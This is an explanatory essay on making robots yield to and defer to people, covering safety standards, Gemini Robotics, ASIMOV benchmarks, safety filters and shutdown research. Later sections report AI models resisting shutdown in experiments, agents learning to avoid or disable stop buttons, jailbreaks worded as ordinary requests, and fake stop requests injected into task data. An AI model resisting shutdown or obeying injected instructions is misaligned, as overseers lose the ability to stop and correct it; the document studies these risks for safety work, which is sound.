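| Safety filter | Locating the person and calculating a safe movement | In some designs |
| Independent safety function | A sensor, a safety controller and a way to stop safely | No |

A robot arm's safety controller treats a VLA like any other task program. If a factory replaced the packing arm's program with a VLA, the scanner would still stop the arm when somebody came too close. The arm would yield as reliably as before, even if the VLA constantly made mistakes.

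That holds only while the safety settings suit the task. A general-purpose robot can change its task with every instruction. Under ISO 10218, an application includes the tool and the part, so an arm that picks up a soft bag and then a sharp-edged bracket has changed its application. A heavier load may also lengthen the arm's stopping distance.

An integrator could set the limits for the most dangerous object the robot might pick up, which would make the robot slow, or restrict the robot to a list of approved objects. The safety system could also adjust its limits using the learned model's identification of what the robot is holding. But then the safety function would no longer be independent of the model, and a model that misidentified a knife as a spoon would weaken the protection.

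### How Gemini Robotics responds to people

Google DeepMind relies on its planning model for much of the yielding. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes the work only once the area is clear. They also report significant gains over the previous version, ER 1.6, on tests of how well the model detects people nearby ("human proximity") and how well it keeps to physical constraints while reasoning about a task ("safety instruction following").

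This is progress for a model that also has to plan the work. But the announcement doesn't report how many times the humanoid encountered a person, how close the person came or how often the robot failed to stop. An integrator who knows only that the new model scored better than an earlier one also can't estimate how often it will fail to detect someone.

Timing matters as much as recognition. Developers reach ER 2 through an online interface, so the video has to travel to the model and the stop request has to travel back. If this took half a second, a person would walk 0.8 metres before the robot began to respond. For the arm in the earlier example, moving at 1 metre per second, the extra half second would add 1.3 metres to the protective separation distance. The robot would also need local software to stop it if the connection failed, because the planning model's stop request could not reach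 it. DeepMind offers a model that runs on the robot itself, but it is a VLA, not the planning model.

Hansen and Xu report that when ER 2 was tested on finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it reached 91.3 per cent accuracy and was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A person walks about 1.5 metres in that time. The test does not measure how quickly the model detects people, but the average error is more than six times the 0.15-second reaction time assumed for the arm.

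Resuming work carries its own risk, because a worker who kneels behind a bin can be hidden from the camera, making the area look clear. In the December 2024 accident, a colleague restarted a robot without knowing that a maintenance worker was still inside its enclosure. A planning model that resumes by itself could make the same mistake, so it should have to establish that the person has left, not just that she is out of view.

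Google DeepMind does not present any of this as a safety function. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, says the models are designed to stop work when they detect someone entering their operating area, but that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the stricter model card for ER 2, DeepMind tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in any area where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage.

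Parada, by contrast, calls stopping the robot safely when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". That describes the behaviour fairly, but the standards also require proof of how reliably it works. Together, the documents imply that a customer who wants to run these robots among people has to get the protection from somewhere else.

DeepMind compares its overall approach, which combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. No slice is a perfect barrier, but several together help prevent accidents. This works if the safeguards fail in different situations. If the planning model and a safety filter rely on the same camera, glare from a window could make both fail at once.

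### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

DeepMind tests robot models with the ASIMOV benchmarks. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, describes three parts of the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. The first tests whether a model can assess physical risks and how severe an injury would be. The second tests whether it keeps to the limits of a particular robot body, such as a maximum force or reach. The third tests whether it can detect a danger developing in a video. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the project's website, the team used generative AI to make realistic images and videos of safe situations turning unsafe. Researchers can therefore test a model on dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, although a generated scene may lack the clutter and poor lighting of a real warehouse.

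*ARC* reports that every major model the ASIMOV team tested broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images at the same time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so current models may do considerably better. The team also trained models to reason explicitly about the constraints in their instructions, which improved the models' scores and produced written reasoning that people could check.

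The result shows that an instruction is a weak way to set a limit. A developer can include a gripper force limit of 140 newtons in a planning model's instructions, but the model's plans may still exceed it. A limit set in the robot's safety controller applies to every movement.

ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests the planning model as a supervisor of the VLA. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. A laser scanner can't do these things. It can stop an arm near a person, but it can't detect that the cup the arm is about to hand her contains boiling water.

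*ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests an AI model's behaviour without certifying the whole robot or settling what a robot may do at a given site. *ARC* proposes two further layers to fill those gaps, so this argument supports its own proposal. The point about certification is still sound, since a test score for the planning model doesn't cover the cameras, the connection, the VLA or the brakes.

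### What changed with Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model (VLA), Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents it as safer, more reliable and more dexterous. The team tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Its success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, and it finished 20 to 30 per cent faster.

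Faster work can require more space around the robot. Using the earlier figures, increasing an arm's speed from 1 to 1.25 metres per second would raise its protective separation distance from 1.48 to 1.79 metres. The new model may also save time in ways that would not affect this distance, such as hesitating less.

Apollo 2 also used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96 per cent. The planning model tracked the work while the VLA moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. The success rate measures only bracket handling, so it does not show whether the robot would reliably yield to people.

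A new benchmark called ASIMOV-Jailbreak is more relevant to yielding. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to get round a model's safety rules, and the benchmark contains hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as normal ones. For instance, someone might tell a robot to keep going because the person in the aisle is a shop-window dummy. DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 82 per cent for ER 2.

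Press reports differ on what those figures measure. 凤凰网 treats them as results on the new benchmark, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not identify the 99.5 per cent as a score on it. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5. If they are typical, about one disguised request in six would get past ER 2, and one in 200 would get past Argon. The improvement is large, but someone trying to misuse a robot could try 200 wordings in an afternoon. Rewording a request has no effect on a laser scanner, because it doesn't process language.

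### A filter between the model and the arm

A safety filter corrects the VLA's movements without changing the VLA itself. The alternative is to train the VLA to be careful, usually by penalising collisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *VLSA* that such training is expensive, needs safe data from real robots and trades safety against other goals. If a model earned 1 point for finishing a task and lost 10 for a collision, training it to maximise its points would lead it to accept up to a 10 per cent chance of a collision to finish.

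Their filter, AEGIS, uses a control barrier function, the kind of formula that Parma and colleagues used to slow an arm near a person. It works in several steps:

1. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "Red milk carton".
2. A second learned model finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
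3. Two depth cameras measure the points on the object's surface. The software discards the outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest.
4. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. The filter calculates h, the shortest distance between the two.
5. Whenever the VLA proposes a movement, the filter looks for the closest movement to it that keeps h from falling too fast.

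In symbols, the filter chooses the movement u that minimises

‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −10h

where u_VLA is the movement the VLA proposed. As in Parma and colleagues' filter, the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as the gap closes. If the proposed movement already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The first step is necessary because a filter that avoided every object would stop an arm from touching a bowl it has to pick up. The filter therefore needs information about the task as well as where things are.

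### What happened when the team tested it

Hu and colleagues built a test set of 16 simulated tasks in which an arm moved household objects, such as putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. They made two versions of each task, one with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle directly in the arm's way, and ran each of the 32 versions 50 times with the objects in different positions. A collision did not end a run, so a robot could hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

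The experiment compared π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model, with and without the filter. In one version the gripper could only change position, and in the other it could also rotate.

| | VLA alone | VLA with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision, position only | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Runs without a collision, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, position only | 50.9% | 68.1% |
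| Tasks completed, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed, full movement | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The VLA alone hit something in more than four runs out of five. The original version of these tasks rarely put anything in the arm's way, so the VLA had little opportunity to learn to avoid obstacles. This suggests that a robot whose training examples contain no people reaching across the table would have learned nothing that would make it stop for a hand.

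With the filter, the arm was about four times as likely to avoid a collision. Safety and productivity often conflicted in the cells described earlier, but here the arm also completed more tasks overall, because an obstacle that it knocks over can hide the object it is looking for.

The long tasks were an exception. With full movement, the filter reduced the share completed by eight percentage points, though with position only it raised the share from 35.8 to 43.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into places that the VLA's training data rarely covered, such as unusually high above the table. The VLA may then behave erratically and fail to resume its task. This probably has more chances to happen in a longer task. So an engineer can't assume that a filter that makes only small corrections will leave the rest of the robot's behaviour unchanged.

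The team also tried the filter on a real arm, in two tasks with two levels of difficulty each. The arm ran into the obstacles when the VLA controlled it alone, and went around them when the filter was added. The results are in a video, and the paper gives no collision rate for the real arm.

### Why a proof did not prevent the collisions

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle, provided that the filter has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Nearly a third of the runs with full movement still included a collision. The learned models sometimes picked the wrong object or misjudged the obstacle's position, and the software sometimes underestimated the obstacle's size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could hit something while the gripper kept clear.

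These gaps would matter more with a person in place of the milk carton. The team did not test the filter with people, and it was not designed for them, but its steps show what a version for people would have to add.

To remove outliers, the software discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the object's centre. For a carton, these are mostly stray measurements, but for a person leaning over a table, they could include her outstretched hand, the part most likely to be near the gripper. The filter also tracks only one obstacle, so it can't track a person's two hands separately.

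The carton also stays still, whereas a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 8 centimetres between two updates of a filter that runs 20 times a second. As built, the condition on h limits only how fast the robot closes the gap. To protect a moving person, the filter would need either her speed or an assumed value, like the one in the separation formula for robot arms. If she approached at 1.6 metres per second, even a motionless gripper would break the condition once she was within 16 centimetres, and the robot would have to back away.

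Handing an object to a person is harder still, because the robot has to bring its gripper to the same hand it must avoid hitting. A rule that keeps the gripper and the hand apart would make the handover impossible, but exempting the hand would remove the protection where the person needs it. The safety filter would probably have to switch from keeping a distance to limiting speed and force.

The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, or about 2 per cent of each cycle. The proof covers this calculation but not the learned models that identify what to avoid. Those models are the weak point, so such a filter is useful as an extra layer of protection but poorly suited to being the last one.

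Other designs check the robot at different stages. A table in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, lists RoboSafe, which runs safety checks on proposed actions and the robot's recent history, and can block an action or request a new plan. CORE works closer to the motors, using images to mark out regions that matter for safety and filtering the commands from the robot's controller. A robot in a kitchen would need both kinds of check. A check on the plan can stop the robot from pouring hot water while somebody's hand is in the sink, but it is too coarse to assess a gap of 5 centimetres. A filter on the motor commands can assess the gap but has no information about the water's temperature.

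### Why certification needs a failure rate

Performance level (PL) d, the usual grade for detecting people, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose people come within reach of a robot ten times an hour. A learned detector that missed one approach in a thousand would fail about once every 100 hours, which is ten thousand times the allowed rate. To meet the limit, it could miss at most one approach in ten million.

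Showing this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten an hour, that would take three million hours, the same as showing that a humanoid does not fall over. The count would be meaningful only if the test conditions resembled the robot's workplace, because a detector that has never missed anyone in a bright factory may miss people in a dim one.

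A conventional scanner avoids most of this work because it only has to detect that something is there. A result with a test cylinder should therefore also hold for a leg. The main remaining risk is that a component breaks, and engineers can calculate the chance of that from the failure rates of the parts. For conventional software, standards rely on a controlled process of specification, review and testing, so that an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that meets it.

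A learned detector can miss a person even when its hardware is working and its code has no errors. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a crouching worker". Its misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. It might detect almost everyone but repeatedly miss one man who wears a dark coat and kneels to do his job, so an average miss rate of one in ten million could hide a much higher rate for him.

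Two detection models trained on similar images tend to miss the same people, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two detectors that each missed one person in 10,000 would both miss only one in 100 million. A camera paired with a radar or a laser scanner is a better combination, because conditions that defeat one may not affect the other.

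Updates also make a learned model harder to rely on. Developers can adapt DeepMind's on-device VLA to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. But the new robot has its own mass, reach and stopping distance, so it needs a new safety assessment, which takes much longer. Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, argues that robots' capabilities and the safety framework are moving in opposite directions. Reichwein runs an AI company and treats the gap between them as a commercial question. The gap is real, but it is smaller for a robot whose safety function is separate from the learned model, because the developer can retrain the model without changing the part that stops the robot.

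### Should AI ever be the safety function?

People in the industry disagree about whether robots should rely on AI for safety. NVIDIA aims to make AI detection of people certifiable with Halos for Robotics (June 2026). A July 2026 article in the trade magazine EHS Today argues that AI should never be responsible for safety in a warehouse.

The case for certifying AI is that simple scanners miss some hazards, such as a person on a ladder or an arm reaching over a table. A camera with a learned detector can detect both, so refusing to use it would leave some people needlessly unprotected.

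The argument against relying on a learned model to yield is that a learned detector fails in ways nobody can list in advance. A manager who believes the robot recognises people may also remove a safety fence that was working.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a learned detector can only make the robot more cautious. The detector can stop or slow the robot, but it can't cancel a stop or raise a speed limit set by a simpler sensor, such as a scanner. If it misses a person, the scanner still protects them, and if it mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker, the robot loses a few seconds. The detector doesn't need a certified failure rate, because nobody relies on it for basic protection.

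The rule would prevent most of the productivity gains that AI could offer. Bricher and Müller's robot worked faster because learned image recognition let it move faster near a thigh than near a hand. The rule would forbid this unless the recognition were reliable enough for a safety function. The commercial pressure to certify AI comes largely from uses like this, in which a correct detection lets the robot do more.

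Humanoids are the hardest case. Digit 5 has to recognise an approaching person early enough to sit down, and a scanner mounted on a body that walks, bends and crouches can't monitor a steady horizontal plane. If no simple sensor can detect people in time, Agility's customers must either rely on AI or keep the barriers. They should then ask for a miss rate measured under stated lighting, clothing and postures, with people who did not appear in the training data. Until a maker can supply one, barriers are the better choice, even though they take up floor space.

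## Is making way for a person the same as deferring to one?

Making way for a person differs from deferring to one. A robot makes way when it gives up floor space briefly and then carries on with its plan, whereas it defers when it lets somebody else's decision replace that plan.

Suppose a mobile robot is taking a pallet of paint to dock 4 and stops because a visitor on a factory tour steps into the aisle. The visitor tells it to leave the pallet there so she can read the labels, but the shift supervisor tells it to continue to the dock. The robot has already yielded to the visitor by stopping, and would have done so even if neither of them had spoken. Once she steps aside, it can move again, but its yielding rule doesn't determine whose instruction it should follow.

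A robot can also defer without yielding. If the supervisor ordered it to drive on while the visitor was still in the aisle and it simply obeyed, it would hit her.

### What the robot has to know

To yield, the robot needs little more than a distance and a speed. The visitor's job and intentions don't enter the calculation. To defer, it needs answers to harder questions:

- Who is speaking? In a noisy hall, the robot may pick up the words "leave it here" without being able to tell whose they are.
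- What does the speaker want? "Leave it here" could mean the pallet, or it could mean that the robot should stay put as well.
- Does the speaker have authority over this decision? The supervisor decides where pallets go, but he has no right to decide that the visitor may be run over.
- Which order counts if two people disagree?
- What if an order is harmful, such as one to put the pallet in front of a fire exit?

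Ordinary equipment is enough to answer some of these questions. A badge or a signed command from a tablet could confirm that the supervisor is who he claims to be, but not that his order is a good one.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) divides the power to stop a machine into four parts: what people can physically interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The stop button on an escalator is the simplest case, because anyone may press it and anyone can recognise the danger. Similarly, the visitor needs no training to see that the robot is about to hit a shelf, so her "stop" should count. But her opinion about the robot's destination shouldn't count, because she doesn't know which lorry is waiting at dock 4.

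### When the visitor and the supervisor disagree

One workable rule is that an order to do less needs less authority than an order to do more. Applied to the pallet, it gives these results:

| Visitor | Supervisor | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | "Carry on" | Stops until the supervisor has checked why she objected |
| "Carry on" | "Stop" | Stops |
| "Take it to dock 2" | "Take it to dock 4" | Goes to dock 4 |
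| Says nothing | "Leave it by the fire exit" | Refuses and reports the problem |

This is close to how factories already treat stopping and restarting. But a visitor who enjoys stopping the robot can hold up the work, much as people can exploit a robot that always gives way. A needless stop can also hurt someone. Perez notes, for example, that stopping an escalator abruptly can injure its riders.

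Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A robot that relied on bystanders to object would have the same weakness.

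In the last row of the table, the robot refuses an order. Whether it is still deferring to people depends largely on what it does next. If it stays where it is and reports the problem, people still make the next decision. If it drives the pallet to a place that its software rates as better, it has replaced the supervisor's decision with its own.

### The off-switch game

These rules come from outside the robot. Some AI researchers have asked whether a robot could have its own reason to accept a person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model in which a robot's only goal is to produce as much value as possible for the person it works for. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much good it would do that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person objects,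 the robot switches off.

Suppose the robot could reach dock 4 sooner by crossing a newly coated floor. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the coating is dry, in which case the shortcut is worth 10 to the supervisor, and a 0.3 probability that it is wet, in which case the shortcut is worth −20 to him. The supervisor knows whether the coating is dry.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
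- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a supervisor who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is the best option because the supervisor lets the robot go when the floor is dry and stops it when the floor is wet, so the robot keeps the gain and avoids the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some chance to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot built this way has no reason to disable its off switch, because a person who presses it gives the robot useful information. A lightning strike that cut the power would not, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to one.

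Real supervisors make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with chance e, whether the floor is wet or dry, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting at once, which is worth 1, as long as e is below 6/13 (about 0.46), so even a rather unreliable adviser is worth consulting.

When the robot is more confident, with chances of 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the threshold falls to about 0.10. The table also includes a supervisor who errs 5 per cent of the time and a visitor who errs 30 per cent of the time.

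| | Robot 70% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 8.5 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 7 | 9.5 |
| Defer to the supervisor | 6.35 | 8.98 |
| Defer to the visitor | 3.1 | 6.35 |
| Error rate above which acting is better | 0.46 | 0.10 |

If the robot put the chance of a dry floor at 70 per cent, it would accept either the supervisor's or the visitor's decision. At 95 per cent it would still consult the supervisor but ignore the visitor, because if the visitor shouted "stop", the robot would lower its estimate only to 89 per cent and would still judge crossing worthwhile.

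A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The value of deferring also depends on the type of error the person makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person who errs at different rates about good and bad actions. In the first example, deferring would be worth 0 if a nervous visitor objected to everything, and 1, the same as not asking, if a tired supervisor approved everything.

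### What happens when the robot is wrongly sure

If p is the chance that the action is good, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it is not, deferring beats acting when

e < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

As p approaches 1, this limit falls to zero, so deference that depends on the robot's uncertainty disappears as the robot becomes sure of itself, whether or not its confidence is justified. Suppose the coating is wet three times in ten, but the robot estimates one in twenty. It ignores the visitor and earns an average of 1 per crossing, when listening to her would have earned 3.1. This kind of deference is weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to stop it.

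The margin can be much smaller than 10 per cent. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a digital assistant that is 90 per cent sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. It expects a large benefit if she does and a small loss if she doesn't, so asking her raises the expected value only from 40 to 40.5. The assistant does better by booking without asking if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, and people mishear, lie and deceive themselves at least that often.

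Neth also separates deferring from learning. A robot seeking information has a reason to listen to the supervisor's answer, but not necessarily to obey it. It could ask to cross the floor, be told "no" and cross anyway. That might sometimes be right for a robot with good estimates, but Neth argues that designers adopted the off-switch game because they could not specify a robot's goals correctly, and that specifying its starting estimates correctly is presumably just as hard.

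Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A pallet robot that asked about every turn would be safe to correct, but it would do little useful work.

There are also good reasons not to want perfect obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what she wants can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. If the supervisor says "dock 4" but the paperwork and the waiting lorry both point to dock 5, the helpful response is probably to query the order. However, the advantage of inferring what people want shrinks or reverses if the robot has the wrong model of what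 they care about, and Milli and colleagues suggest erring on the side of obedience.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot with information the person lacks sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. A little communication between them can even make the robot defer less. This matters in a warehouse, where a robot may have a sensor reading from behind a rack, where the supervisor can't see.

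The model also includes only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work. This omission is serious for the pallet robot, which would presumably serve the supervisor's interests and treat the visitor's objection only as evidence about what he wants. If she said "stop" because the robot frightened her, and he didn't care, the robot would give her objection no weight, whereas a yielding rule would protect her for her own sake.

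### A stop rule that leaves out the estimates

Under a fixed stop rule, the robot stops when somebody orders it to, regardless of its software's confidence. If the robot's estimates are right, giving the visitor this power reduces the average value from 8.5 to 6.35 in the 95 per cent column, but the rule also ensures that a mistake in those estimates can't cancel a stop.

A large penalty for disobedience has the same flaw as a penalty for collisions, because the robot would still disobey if the task were valuable enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game in which the robot is unsure what a person prefers. According to Perez's summary, no ordinary scale of value can express the rule that a robot must never disobey a shutdown, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The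 designer has to rank obeying a shutdown above everything else, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B.

Engineers avoid the difficulty by making the stop independent of the robot's decisions, as with an emergency-stop circuit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of AI agents build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends milder interventions, such as slowing an agent down or redirecting it without ending the job.

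Records of past failures suggest that many systems lack even a basic way for people to stop them. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where the harm was physical, as with vehicles and robots, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system, not the legal authority. These figures are rough because they rely on the models' classifications and reported incidents are not a random sample.

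A stop rule can only keep the pallet where it is. To choose between dock 2 and dock 4, the robot still needs some way to recognise who has authority over the job.

### Keeping interruptions out of what a robot learns

Frequent stops can also teach a robot that learns from rewards to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that. In the same way, a robot might learn to avoid the aisle where a strict supervisor works or, if it had the means, to disable its stop button.

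Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it ends up learning. It should come to behave as if nobody would ever stop it again, however often people have stopped it before. Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, imposed from outside, and not as part of the task.

The second step depends on the learning method. Q-learning values each move by the best action that could follow it. A forced stop doesn't change which action would have been best, so it doesn't change the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, even if a person forced it, so the robot learns that supervised places are bad. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

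*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test of whether an agent will accept being interrupted. A simulated agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and may be interrupted on the way, but it can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent ignores the button. Q-learning meets this condition, but Sarsa and policy-gradient methods don't unless they are modified. Developers often train language models with relatives of policy-gradient methods, so we can't assume that a modern robot is safely interruptible.

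The guarantee also requires that the button sometimes fail, which no factory would accept for an emergency stop. The robot has to explore to learn properly, and a button that always worked could prevent this. In the proof, the chance that a press takes effect starts below 1 and only gradually approaches it. On one permitted schedule, with its constant set to 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still do nothing after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows the exploration. A factory would have to keep a stop that always works and accept that the proof no longer strictly applies.

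Orseau and Armstrong's approach has two further limits for the pallet robot. They want the robot to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, "not ... by anyone at any time", so the designers still have to decide whether the visitor may interrupt it. And a robot that learns as if nobody will stop it has no reason to prepare for a stop. If the supervisor switches it off every night at two, the robot should put the pallet down first, but they think getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

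Interruptions pose a further problem when robots learn together, because they can change the joint behaviour that the group learns. If the supervisor keeps stopping one truck at a junction, for instance, the others may learn to rely on it being there. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to such groups.

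### Would a capable robot resist a shutdown?

Safe interruptibility concerns what a robot learns from past stops, but a robot that can plan might also foresee that a future stop would prevent it from finishing its task. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about such agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, which again leaves out cases where the visitor and the supervisor want different things.

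Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that results like Thornley's show dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. Thornley's agent compares running with not running before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this with a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An order can change what an agent prefers and is also evidence that carrying on might be harmful.

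That reply is persuasive for a robot that cares what people want and reads their orders correctly. But where the reply relies on orders as evidence, it has the same weakness as the off-switch game. A robot that is sure the floor is dry will conclude that the supervisor's "stop" is probably a mistake.

Thorstad also warns that training agents not to resist shutdown can make them worse at their work. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, train agents to have no preference about how long they keep running, so that they have no reason to resist. In one small grid, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run, but one trained this way chooses the short run half the time. A pallet robot with the same training might skip a recharge that would have let it make ten more deliveries.

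### What the experiments have found

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted being shut down. Palisade had earlier reported resistance in a digital test, in which a model works through maths problems and is then told that asking for the next one will shut it down.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers investigated the cause using a modified version of the maths test. They ran the company's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions and counted a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately accepted the shutdown.

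| What the instructions told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

Two OpenAI models also complied every time under the clearer instructions. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions, not a drive to survive. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths or saving its work, and often about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

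The team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions did not remove all resistance to shutdown. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A commenter on the post argued that the model did recognise that avoiding shutdown would help its task, but that explicit instructions outweighed this. Developers can't write an instruction for every such case in advance.

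The two explanations lead to the same problem on the factory floor. If a supervisor says "get this to dock 4 whatever happens" and later says "stop", the robot must rank two instructions from the same person. A robot that finishes the delivery instead of stopping is dangerous even if it has no interest in its own survival.

Thorstad also points out that the maths experiments all used versions of one task, that continuing would not have caused serious harm, and that the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came mostly from one model, Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the experiments. They matter less for a pallet robot, because it would be bad enough if the robot ignored a single ordinary stop.

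### Checking who gave the order

More recent tests cover more tasks and newer models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at various points in recordings of software agents at work and observed how seven models responded, running 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their trusted operator, much as a robot might check the supervisor's badge.

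The team also ran a smaller set without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a fake stop request in data the model read during its task, and the correct response was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, one collection of tasks.

| Model | Ignored a real stop, check available | Ignored a real stop, no check | Obeyed a fake stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
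| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a request, those that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the real requests when it could not check the sender, and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request.

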